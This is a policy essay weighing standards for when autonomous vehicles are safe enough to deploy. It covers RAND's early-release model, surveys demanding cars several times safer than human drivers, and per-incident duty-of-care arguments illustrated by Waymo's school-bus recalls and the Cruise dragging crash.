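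RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two possible futures. In one, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than human drivers. They become about 90% safer by 2035 and cover 80% of all miles after 40 years, and by 2070 they have saved 1.1 million lives. In the other, regulators keep the cars off the market until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. Buyers then trust them more, so the cars reach 80% of miles in 30 years, but by 2070 they have saved 580,000 lives.

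A simplified version of the calculation reveals which assumptions matter most:

lives saved in a year = deaths without automated cars × their share of miles × reduction in the death rate

The totals in the table are based on the assumptions that 37,000 people a year would otherwise die, that the automated share of miles rises in a straight line to 80%, and that every automated car on the road receives each improvement. The first two rows follow RAND's two futures. The totals are lower than RAND's, partly because RAND assumed traffic would grow, but early release still saves about 1.9 times as many lives as waiting.

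| Release | How much safer than people | Cars reach 80% of miles | Lives saved by 2070 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10%, rising to 90% by 2035 | 2060 | 780,000 |
| 2040 | 90% | 2070 | 400,000 |
| 2020 | 10%, rising to 90% by 2040 | 2060 | 760,000 |
| 2020 | 10%, with no improvement | 2060 | 90,000 |
| 2025 | 90% | 2055 | 800,000 |

The initial 10% advantage accounts for little of the benefit of early release. If the cars never improved on it, early release would save fewer lives than waiting 20 years for much better ones. How fast they improve hardly matters, as long as they eventually do, but the length of the wait matters a great deal. If developers needed only five more years to make the cars 90% safer, and buyers then adopted them faster, waiting would save slightly more lives than early release.

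*The Enemy of Good* acknowledges that rapid improvement without widespread use would make the policies roughly equal, but considers such improvement implausible. That judgment was reasonable in 2017, when developers had small test fleets and expected their software to learn from driving.

The number of lives lost to a single year's delay is even less certain. In the first row of the table, the cars save only about 50 lives in their first year, because hardly anyone has one. If a year's delay also set back all later adoption by a year, about 27,000 more people would die by 2070. If buyers soon caught up, the number would be closer to 50. Anyone who says that each year of waiting leads to thousands of deaths is assuming that buyers would not catch up.

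RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a robotics start-up, and had earlier worked on Google's driverless car project. RAND said that neither he nor those companies had influenced the work.

### Slotkin's public-health case

In December 2025 the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin revived the argument in a *New York Times* essay, this time using Waymo's record over about 100 million driverless miles. In an interview carried by New Hampshire Public Radio (2025), he compared the daily toll of driving to losing a plane full of people and said, "If this was a disease, we would have declared war."

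His main analogy was with a clinical trial, which researchers sometimes stop early because the treatment is working so well that they can no longer justify withholding it from the control group. Skeptic's *Driverless Cars and Human Error* uses the same comparison, with human drivers as the control group.

Slotkin and the cardiologist Eric Topol followed the essay with an open letter in May 2026, and 18 other clinicians initially signed it. Axios' *Doctors rally behind autonomous vehicles as public health issue* (2026) reports that the doctors asked state and local governments to replace "unwarranted regulatory barriers" with rules based on evidence. They also asked for federal reporting requirements for every company, because only Waymo was publishing the kind of data they needed. Slotkin said that neither he nor Topol was paid for this advocacy or had a financial interest in a driverless-car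 company.

The letter, as published by Doximity, cites a study by Waymo employees that found Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers on the same streets. If that figure is right and applies equally to deaths, Waymo's cars would pass both RAND's 10% test and its 75% test, and the choice between the tests would matter mainly for companies with weaker records. It would also undermine RAND's reason for early release, because Waymo would have become much safer with only a few thousand cars. But this took many years, so it does not show that delaying release would do little harm.

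The analogy to a medical trial is imperfect because Waymo chooses where its cars drive instead of assigning them at random, and pedestrians haven't consented to take part. Michael Barnard's reply to Slotkin in CleanTechnica, *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles*, accepts that cars need only be measurably better than human drivers, but argues that the trial is incomplete because the data come from a limited set of cities and conditions. Someone can therefore agree with Slotkin about the threshold and still doubt that any company has met it.

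The benefit will also take time. The New Republic's *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths* counts fewer than 4,000 robotaxis among the 285 million vehicles registered in the United States. It cites S&P Global Mobility's forecast that autonomous vehicles will make up only 0.5% of the US light-vehicle market by 2035. Armaan Malhotra, Avery Nathens and colleagues modelled a more hopeful scenario in *JAMA Surgery*, in which these vehicles cover 10% of the distance Americans travel by 2035 and cut the risk of injury by 80%. Scimex's *Self-driving cars could help avoid traffic injuries* reports that this would prevent more than a million injuries. But the forecast of injuries without automated cars was so uncertain that the improvement fell within its margin of error.

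### Whose driving makes up the average

The human average includes people who drive drunk, text at the wheel or have just passed their test. *Toward an Effective Long-Term Strategy for Preventing Motor Vehicle Crashes and Injuries* (2014) reports that Americans aged 15 to 20 held 6–7% of driving licences but were involved in 19% of road deaths. A car that beats the average may therefore drive worse than most of the people who would ride in it.

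Suppose, for illustration, that dangerous drivers cover 5% of all miles and cause ten times as many deaths per mile as everyone else. The average death rate is then 1.45 times the ordinary driver's:

0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.45

A car 10% safer than this average would still cause about 30% more deaths per mile than an ordinary driver. It would have to be 31% safer than average to match that driver.

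People who defend the average driver as the benchmark reply that drunk drivers are part of the danger on real roads, and that their victims include careful people. They argue that a policy that lowers total deaths is worth having even if the best drivers gain nothing by switching. This reply works only if automated cars replace a typical mixture of driving. In the example, replacing a dangerous driver's miles cuts deaths over those miles by 87%, while replacing an ordinary driver's miles raises deaths by 30%. A robotaxi that takes people home from bars might save many lives, but the same car might increase deaths if it mostly replaced sober commuters. Regulators who accept the average as their benchmark need to know whose driving the cars will replace.

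The average also changes over time. In 1976, human-driven cars killed nearly three times as many people per mile as they do now, and NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates that US road deaths fell for 16 consecutive quarters up to early 2026. A car 10% safer than the national average of 2024 would have been less than 3% safer than the average of 2025. The choice of baseline therefore matters. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) defines positive risk balance against a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. A new car with automatic braking is a higher standard than the average car on the road, which may be many years old.

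### More miles and cheaper measures

Safer cars can still increase the number of deaths if they lead people to travel more. In *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, Zipper (2026), a transport researcher at MIT, gives the example of automated cars that are 20% safer per mile but increase total driving by 30%. Crashes would rise by 4%, since 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. Zipper expects extra driving because people can work or relax on the way, and because robotaxis cover many miles with nobody inside. Some passengers would switch from trains and buses, which are much safer than cars. CleanTechnica adds that people who stop walking to the shop or the bus stop lose the health benefits of exercise.

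This objection is serious for a car that barely beats the average. If all driving were automated, an 11% increase in traffic would cancel out a 10% safety advantage, while traffic would have to quadruple to cancel out a 75% advantage. RAND's model allows for extra travel, so the effect does not refute its method, though it makes the 10% policy look less secure. Some extra travel also has value that a count of crashes leaves out, such as a blind person's new journeys. The Ethics Commission counted greater mobility for people who cannot drive as a benefit.

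Zipper's other argument is about priorities. Governments could require technology that stops drivers from speeding, restrict the size of heavy pickups and SUVs, install speed cameras, or build roundabouts and protected cycle lanes. He argues that these measures have reliably reduced crashes without adding traffic, and that many cost little. Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a full year without a pedestrian or cyclist death, and neither has robotaxis.

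Ordinary driver assistance could save many lives too. The AAA Foundation's *Examining the Safety Benefits of Partial Vehicle Automation Technologies* estimates that systems already on sale will prevent nearly 250,000 US deaths between 2021 and 2050, or 22% of the deaths that would otherwise occur. The figure depends heavily on how many people buy and use these systems.

The comparison is a good reason not to spend public money on driverless cars ahead of safer streets. It is a weaker reason to ban the cars, because private companies pay for most of the development and a city can build a roundabout while licensing robotaxis. The doctors' letter supports investment in safer roads, speed enforcement and public transport, and RAND's *The Road to Zero* describes a future in which automation, slower road design and better trauma care all reduce deaths. Zipper agrees that governments can pursue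 several measures at once, but he worries that officials who expect technology to solve the problem may put off unpopular decisions about speed limits and street space.

### The risk of a backlash

The argument from lives saved also assumes that the public will tolerate the deaths that early driverless cars cause. If it does not, releasing them early could delay the benefit. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi then dragged her about 20 feet. California regulators fined Cruise, concluding that it had been less than truthful about the event, and General Motors closed the company in December 2024. Cruise's conduct after the crash makes it hard to say how much the crash alone contributed to the closure. Waymo kept expanding, so the episode did not stop the whole industry.

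A backlash would have to be both likely and long to justify a 20-year wait. The simplified calculation can be extended to include the risk that early release might provoke a ban until 2050, after which nearly perfect cars would spread over 30 years. Early release would still save more lives on average than waiting until 2040, unless the chance of such a ban exceeded about 60%. But if the wait for much safer cars were five years, even a small chance of a ban would favour waiting.

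Kalra herself told RAND that the right threshold for approving cars probably lies somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. She did not conclude that regulators should approve cars as soon as they beat the average, and she said that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could cause "the greatest loss of life over time". The threshold depends partly on how much safer than people the public wants a machine to be, which a model of road deaths cannot determine.

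## The view that machines must be several times safer than people

In surveys, many people say they would not ride in a driverless car that is only slightly safer than the average driver. On this view, regulators should not allow driverless cars on the road until they are several times safer than human drivers, commonly four or five times. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer*, a newsletter article, calls for a tenfold reduction in deaths, injuries and crashes. Some supporters argue that regulators should respect what the public will tolerate, and others that a margin is prudent whatever the public thinks. Surveys can support only the first argument, and only if they measure what people would actually accept.

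### Where "four to five times" comes from

The figure comes from a survey of 499 people in China by Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self-Driving Vehicles?*. Interviewers approached people in public places and asked them to rate a series of risks, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people, on a four-step scale from "never accept" to "fully accept". One group judged the risks of ordinary traffic, and the other judged them in a future where self-driving vehicles provided daily transport. The researchers then calculated how low the risk had to be in each group for the same share of people to accept it.

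Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea and compared the results with those from China. Half of the Chinese respondents accepted about 2.1 deaths a year per million people from human drivers, but only 0.5 from self-driving vehicles. The table gives the average ratios across a range of acceptance rates.

| Consequence of the crash | China: times safer | South Korea: times safer |
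|---|---|---|
| Property damage only | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Injury | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| Death | 4.7 | 5.5 |

A car four to five times as safe as human drivers would cause 75–80% fewer deaths. Liu, Yang and Xu called this the tolerable level of risk. Each respondent judged only one kind of vehicle, so none asked for a car five times as safe. The ratio comes from the difference in acceptance between the two groups, and a modest difference can produce a large ratio. For example, if acceptance fell by 20 percentage points for every tenfold increase in risk, and acceptance of a given risk was 13 points lower for self-driving vehicles, the ratio would be 4.5.

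The 2019 survey also set a stricter "broadly acceptable" level of risk, at which half of the respondents would accept self-driving vehicles. This level was about a hundred times lower than the actual risk on the roads, and Insurance Journal (2018) compared it to the safety of rail and commercial aviation. Human drivers also fall short of what respondents call acceptable, since China had an estimated 188 road deaths per million people a year, about 90 times what half of the respondents would accept from human drivers. People still use the roads, so the absolute levels they call acceptable are a poor guide to what they will tolerate. The ratio between the groups is more informative, but in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can't Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the researchers called their single survey "not conclusive".

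Liu, Wang and Vincent then asked 273 Korean students to imagine a taxi ride, either with a human driver of average safety or in a self-driving taxi with the same safety record. On a scale from 1 to 10, willingness to ride averaged 6.1 for the human driver and 4.6 for the self-driving taxi. The researchers told another 120 Koreans that the self-driving taxi was five times as safe, and willingness averaged 5.6, which was not significantly different from the score for the human driver. This is consistent with the fivefold figure but doesn't establish it, because they did not test a taxi two or three times as safe, which might have done as well.

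### Drivers who rate themselves above average

One explanation for these demands is that people compare the car with themselves. In *Safer than the average human driver (who is less safe than me)?*, Nees (2019) surveyed US drivers online and found that most considered themselves safer than average. Most also said a self-driving car would have to be safer than they believed they were before they would feel reasonably safe riding in one, buy one, or allow them on public roads.

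Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, measured the effect in a representative sample of 1,745 Americans. They asked what share of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like the respondent, and the median answer was 66%. To match a driver that safe, a car would have to be about three times as safe as the average driver. They also asked how safe a driverless ride-hailing car would have to be before respondents would take it. Only 11% would ride in one that was 10% safer than the average driver, the lowest threshold RAND compared in its model of waiting. People who rated their own driving more highly wanted the car to be safer.

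Most drivers can correctly believe they are safer than average, because a few dangerous drivers can raise the average crash rate. But only half can be in the safer half, so Shariff and colleagues asked another 896 Americans to rank themselves among all drivers. The median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of drivers, so many respondents must have been wrong.

A third study, of 1,925 people recruited online, tested whether this overconfidence causes the demand for safer machines. Half of the participants read an explanation of the better-than-average effect, with driving as one of its examples. On average, they then ranked themselves at the 61st percentile, while the other participants ranked themselves at the 73rd. They also demanded less of human drivers, but not significantly less of driverless cars. Overall, participants wanted a driverless car to be safer than 79% of drivers and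 a human driver to be safer than 68%. These are ranks, so they do not measure how many times safer the car would have to be.

The experiment suggests that overconfidence is not the main reason people demand more of machines, although a short explanation may not be a strong enough test. In any case, overconfidence would be a bad basis for a rule. Drivers who really are careful have a sound reason to decline a ride in a car that drives worse than they do, but not to stop a worse driver from taking it. If the worry is that drunk and distracted people lower the average, regulators can choose a better human benchmark instead of requiring machines to be five times safer than the average. Waymo, for example, also compares its cars with an imaginary driver who is always attentive and never tired, as Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* explains.

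### Recent surveys and cities with robotaxis

Newer surveys point to a simpler obstacle, which is that most people think driverless cars are more dangerous than ordinary drivers. In YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), a May survey of 1,112 US citizens, 65% said a car driven by an average person was currently safer to ride in, and 7% chose a driverless car. When asked to compare a driverless car with their own driving, 72% chose their own driving, only seven points more, and 8% chose the driverless car. Gallup found that nearly six in ten Americans think roads would be safest with all or mostly human-operated vehicles, three times the share who favoured driverless ones.

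These answers do not show how large a safety margin the public wants. Someone willing to ride in a car that is 10% safer than a human driver will still refuse if they believe the car is more dangerous. If Waymo's published record is right, many respondents are mistaken about its cars, and better evidence may persuade them more than a safer car would.

Worrying about bad human drivers does not seem to make people much more supportive of AI driving either. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement*, analysed a 2024 Pew survey in which 49% of Americans said people in their area were driving less safely than five years earlier. Respondents who worried more about local drivers rated AI driving slightly higher, but they were also less enthusiastic about AI in general, which lowered their rating of AI driving. The two effects almost cancelled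 out.

Few people can judge driverless cars from experience. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) also reports that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in one. Even in Los Angeles County, where Waymo operates, only 5% of 1,280 residents surveyed had recently used a driverless ride service, and most respondents doubted its safety, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

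People may worry less about the technology where robotaxis are common. In a survey reported by InsideEVs, 56% of women in Waymo's service areas said they worried more about the safety of the technology than about harassment or assault by a human driver, compared with 69% of women elsewhere. Familiarity may explain the difference, but residents of the cities Waymo chose may have been more open to the technology from the start.

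Texas provides a counterexample. In Austin, where Tesla launched its Robotaxi service, 73% of people polled said the company should not operate it, compared with 65% in Houston and 60% in Dallas, according to FOX 4's *Poll* of June 2026. The poll had links to SAVE-US, a group that publicises the service's crashes, so its wording may have influenced the answers. People in Austin may also have been reacting to Tesla's record rather than to driverless cars in general.

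### Control and unfamiliar errors

Passengers in a driverless car also give up control. A University of Texas at Austin survey found that three in four Americans want to be able to take over if something goes wrong. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people judge new and uncontrollable dangers more harshly than familiar ones. But loss of control cannot be the whole explanation, because both research teams found that people preferred a human taxi driver to an equally safe machine, and a taxi passenger does not control the steering either.

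The loss of control is also a weak reason for a stricter rule. People who want to stay in control can keep driving, and pedestrians have never controlled the cars around them. The objection would matter much more if a government planned to make driverless cars compulsory.

Others object that a machine makes errors no person would make. Liu and colleagues found that people feared a self-driving taxi more than one driven by a person, even when the self-driving taxi was five times as safe. Shariff and colleagues connect such reactions to betrayal aversion, an especially strong dislike of harm from something that is supposed to protect us. In an earlier experiment they describe, people preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Among 10,000 people, the first would leave 200 unprotected, while the second would leave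 100 unprotected and harm one. Unless the harm from the vaccine is far worse than the disease, this preference is a bias, and a regulator who followed it on the roads would accept more deaths to avoid a few that seem worse.

Part of the worry is reasonable, however, because a strange error may come from a software fault that the whole fleet shares but that has not yet caused a recorded crash.

### A margin for uncertainty

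Uncertainty about the cars' true crash rate is the best reason to demand a margin. Suppose a company's cars had 8 serious crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had 10. The cars look 20% safer, but cars exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have 8 crashes or fewer about a third of the time by luck. If a regulator allowed no more than 4 crashes over that distance, these equally dangerous cars would pass only about 3% of the time.

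Cars that were really twice as safe as people would fail the stricter test more than half the time. The test also becomes unnecessary as evidence accumulates. After ten times as many miles, when human drivers would be expected to have 100 crashes, cars no safer than people would have 80 or fewer only about 2% of the time, so a 20% advantage would be convincing.

A safety margin also protects against errors that more miles do not remove. The company may have compared its cars with the wrong human drivers, a software update may make the cars less safe, or cheap rides may add traffic. The size of the margin should depend on how large these errors could be. It might be reasonable to require a new company with a short record to be several times safer than the human benchmark, but this argument does not support permanently requiring every company to be five times safer.

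### Who profits and who bears the risk

A driverless-car company earns money from its trips, while pedestrians and other drivers bear some of the risk without having agreed to it. That seems unfair, though taxi and delivery companies do the same with human drivers. A pedestrian is better off if a robotaxi replaces a more dangerous driver, whoever profits. The objection about fairness is strongest when the company's cars increase someone's risk.

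A high average standard does not rule this out. Imagine a car that has one-twentieth as many crashes as human drivers on 97% of its miles and 50% more on the other 3%, perhaps in heavy rain. If people crash equally often in both conditions, the car is more than ten times as safe on average:

0.97 × 0.05 + 0.03 × 1.5 ≈ 0.094

Changing Lanes therefore combines its tenfold demand with a rule that the car may not perform worse than human drivers in any approved operating condition. This rule answers the fairness objection better than the tenfold demand does. Making companies pay for the harm they cause would help too. The profit motive is also a reason for outsiders to check a company's safety figures, because the company gains if regulators believe them.

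HealthDay's *Most Americans Say They Don't Trust Driverless Cars* (2026) reports on research at the University of California San Diego suggesting that fears about job losses and economic fairness may also affect whether people accept driverless cars. Even a much lower crash rate would not reassure a driver who expects to lose work to a robotaxi.

### Lives lost to a stricter rule

The main objection to this view is that it would sacrifice lives that safer cars could save. A fivefold rule would keep out even a car that halved deaths over the same miles. Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that the illusion that we are all above-average drivers is slowing the adoption of cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. If the cars are as safe as he believes, he is right that delay leads to avoidable deaths. But the experiment by Shariff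 and colleagues, and the small gap in YouGov's figures, suggest that correcting the illusion would not change many minds.

In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier presents an objection to the argument from lives saved: a drug company cannot avoid the rules on trials by pointing out that patients would die of cancer anyway. He finds both the argument and the objection compelling. The drug comparison supports a demand for good evidence, but not for a fixed multiple of human safety. Regulators expect a company to show that a new drug works, but do not normally require the drug to work five times as well as the old one.

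Supporters of a wide margin answer that a technology cannot save lives if the public rejects it. Low demand alone does not justify a ban, because even if only 11% of people would ride in a slightly safer car, allowing it would still save a few lives. Their argument also depends on the claim that early crashes would turn the public against later, much safer cars. Liu and colleagues consider this a real danger, because people judge a crash more severely when a self-driving car is involved. They also concede that a fivefold requirement could lead to many avoidable deaths and keep the cars from getting the driving experience they need to improve. They suggest a middle ground and do not intend their safety levels for immediate use in regulation.

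Surveys are also a poor guide to how people will behave once they can try the cars. Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that their questions were hypothetical and that, by many accounts, nervous passengers soon become comfortable.

Opposition can still keep driverless cars off the road. In YouGov's May survey, 51% opposed driverless taxis in their own city or town and 31% supported them. The Argument's *Please let the robots have this one* reports that Massachusetts and Washington state have considered banning autonomous vehicles without a human driver. At a hearing in Boston, city councillor Julia Mejia objected on grounds other than crash rates, saying that Waymo would let people "choose to not support humans".

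A single crash can also affect public opinion more than the average crash rate. After a Waymo car collided with a motorbike in south London on 27 June 2026, a photograph circulated online. O'Malley (2026) wrote in a newsletter that many people treated it as proof that the cars were dangerous and did not belong on British streets. A large fleet of cars ten times as safe as human drivers would still have regular crashes.

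## The view that a good average does not excuse particular failures

A pedestrian injured by an automated car will want to know whether the car should have avoided the crash, which the fleet's average crash rate does not show. On this view, an automated driving system owes other people the same care as a human driver on every occasion, and a company must answer for each lapse even if its cars rarely crash. The best-known advocates are Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, and William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) calls "safer than a human driver" a superficial metric. Koopman and Widen agree that automated cars should not increase total harm, but they deny that meeting this condition is enough to make the cars acceptable.

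### A duty of care on each occasion

If a human driver with no accidents in 30 years runs a red light and hits a cyclist, a court will ask how a careful driver would have behaved at that junction. The driver's record may earn a lighter sentence, but it does not make the driver any less negligent. Koopman (2024) wrote in a set of slides that safe drivers get no free passes to run red lights.

Koopman and Widen, in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, propose that courts treat software the same way. They would create a legal fiction, the "Computer Driver", which a judge or jury could find negligent whenever it took less care than an attentive, unimpaired human driver would have in similar circumstances. In practice the manufacturer would pay. British law also compares automated vehicles with "careful and competent" human drivers.

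Such a rule would be easier to apply than a statistical one. A jury can watch a video of one crash and decide whether the car drove carefully, without waiting for hundreds of millions of miles of data. The injured person would also not have to find the fault inside a neural network.

The rule allows for some crashes, because even careful drivers cannot avoid every one. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, the child had run across the street from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said its car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to less than 6, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. If that is right, the car reacted better than an attentive person would have. But there were other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and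 a careful driver might have slowed down before the child appeared. People can disagree about how much care a situation calls for, so judging each case separately does not settle what is safe enough.

The rule is easiest to defend when a company has chosen the dangerous behaviour. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) mentions a system whose developers programmed it to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, which led to a US recall. Koopman and Widen also point out that NHTSA has historically decided whether to act by looking for a specific defect or a pattern of incidents, rather than considering a vehicle's overall effect on risk. American recall law therefore already follows part of their view.

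A human driver who runs a red light may have to pay a fine or damages but usually keeps their licence. The comparison with human drivers therefore supports compensating victims and correcting the fault, but does not by itself support taking a whole fleet off the road after one failure.

### When total deaths fall but pedestrian deaths rise

Koopman and Widen's second concern is risk transfer, in which a technology lowers the total risk but moves some of it onto other people. Suppose automated cars replaced all the human-driven ones in a city. Fewer people would die inside vehicles because the cars never speed or drive drunk, but pedestrians in dark clothing would be at greater risk at night because the cars are bad at detecting them.

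| Deaths in the imaginary city | Human drivers | Automated cars | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 70 | 30 | −57% |
| Pedestrians | 30 | 45 | +50% |
| Total | 100 | 75 | −25% |

The cars have a positive risk balance and save 25 lives a year, but they also kill 15 more pedestrians. A resident who walks everywhere faces 50% more danger and gets no benefit. Governments have tolerated a similar transfer of risk from heavy SUVs, which protect the people inside better than those outside, but that is little reason to allow it again.

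If the city had to choose between these two columns, many people would choose the one with fewer deaths, but the city would probably have other options. The company could make the cars drive more slowly at night or add a sensor that detects body heat. The total alone would give the company no reason to do either. Waymo reports fewer pedestrian injuries than its human benchmarks, so the example does not describe its cars, but a regulator would need separate figures for pedestrians to know that.

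Risk can also shift between neighbourhoods. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work, 11 of them in or near the Tenderloin, a small and poor district. Koopman and Widen find this concerning, although they note that the Tenderloin is one of the busiest places in the country for emergency calls, which alone might explain the cluster.

Regulators can't reasonably require better figures for every possible group, because some groups will look worse by chance. If a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers for everyone, and a regulator checks 20 separate groups with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Regulators would do better to name a few groups in advance, such as pedestrians, cyclists and children, and to collect enough data on each.

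### One blind spot in every car

Human drivers make different mistakes at different times, but cars that share a software fault all make the same mistake until engineers fix the fault. An average can hide this difference. If each of a city's 10,000 human drivers has a one in 10,000 chance of crashing on a given day, independently of the others, the city will average one crash a day and see ten or more in a day only about once in 25,000 years. If 10,000 driverless cars share a fault that makes them all crash in conditions that arise on one day in 10,000, they will also average one crash a day. But they might drive for 27 years with a perfect record and then have 10,000 crashes on the same day.

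Real faults are much less extreme, but some affect every car. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed in May, describes cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. In June the company recalled its software again because cars could enter construction zones on freeways, and NHTSA (2026) put the number of affected vehicles at 3,871.

Koopman warns in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that a positive risk balance may not hold after a change in software, equipment or operating area. Waymo's problems with school buses began with such a change.

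### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car with nobody at the wheel drove around a stopped bus in Atlanta while students were getting off. The agency knew of only one incident, but it concluded that similar ones had probably happened before because Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week.

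Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December, explains the cause. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature was older, but this behaviour began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do.

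Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July, before that release existed, so none of those miles could have revealed the fault. The company installed the release widely in mid-September and had replaced it in every car by 17 November. At two million miles a week, the fleet would have driven roughly 15 million miles with the fault.

In Waymo's first known incident of this kind, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then drove on. Engineers identified the cause in October. On 30 October a safety committee decided to send out a correction ahead of the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The company linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and knew of no collisions. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses.

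Many of the incidents happened in Austin, Texas. Austin ISD (2025), the city's school district, wrote to Waymo on 20 November that the company's cars had illegally passed its school buses 19 times since the school year began. Five of these incidents came after Waymo assured the district, in a letter of 5 November, that it had updated the software. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Some of the five cars may not yet have had the update, since Waymo did not finish installing it on all its cars until 17 November.

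That cannot explain the later violations. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists more on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, which brought the total to 24. The district had asked Waymo to stop driving while buses carry students, from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. Waymo did not stop, and the January violation happened at 7:55 in the morning.

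The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate vehicles, gives a preliminary account of that January morning in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

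So a Waymo car could pass a school bus for reasons other than the fault in the recall report. In this case the car had stopped correctly, but a remote assistant gave it the wrong answer. Under a duty of care, that would not help Waymo much, because the company decided how its cars use remote assistants and whether they obey a wrong answer.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), the agency said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the company finished installing the correction. A query can lead to a new or wider recall, but it is not a finding that the correction failed.

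School bus incidents may have become less frequent even though most of those NHTSA counted came after the correction, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the period since the correction is much longer. If Waymo's cars had passed 30 buses in the two months before the correction and 31 in the ten months after it, the monthly rate would have fallen by about 80%. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that NHTSA keeps the total confidential, so outsiders cannot work out the real rates. Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. Even so, the problem continued after the company said the correction was complete.

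### The Cruise dragging crash

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked hard but hit her before stopping. Koopman and Widen think the robotaxi might have avoided hitting her if it had driven more defensively, but they concentrate on what it did next. The software lost track of the woman under the car and classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after a side impact, so it drove towards the kerb, dragging her. It reached 7.7 miles per hour before it stopped again, with her pinned under the rear.

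A careful driver who has just hit someone finds out where that person is before moving the car. According to Koopman and Widen, Cruise tried to present the crash as a freak event that nobody could have foreseen. The first collision was unusual, but a pedestrian under a car after a crash is a foreseeable danger, and a rule to stay put until someone has checked applies however she got there. *Operational Agency* (2026), a law paper, argues that Cruise breached its duty by failing to program for this danger. It notes that Waymo and Mobileye, another developer, had published designs in which a car stops safely after a collision instead of trying to drive on.

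Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the manoeuvre. It estimated in its recall filing that a crash with a similar risk of serious injury could have recurred once every 10 million to 100 million miles, or between one and ten times per 100 million miles. Human drivers have 51 injury crashes of all kinds over the same distance, so Cruise's cars could have kept the fault and still had a lower injury crash rate than the human average.

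Cruise also failed to tell regulators clearly about the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video it saw at a meeting the next day ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned about the rest from another agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that employees had meant to play the full video at their meetings with officials, but that poor internet connections had interrupted it. The employees had not mentioned the dragging aloud, expecting the officials to notice it themselves.

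Cruise left the dragging out of its written reports to NHTSA as well. California suspended its driverless permits on 24 October 2023. In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete reports. Two months later it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report, and agreed to pay another $500,000.

This matters especially to anyone who judges failures one at a time, because the company usually holds the best evidence. A table of crash rates would list the event as one injury crash whether or not the car had dragged the woman. Only a full account of those few seconds reveals the design mistake. Koopman says that withholding information reduces trust in the industry, and he recommends more openness about incidents and what companies do to correct them.

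### The San Francisco power cut

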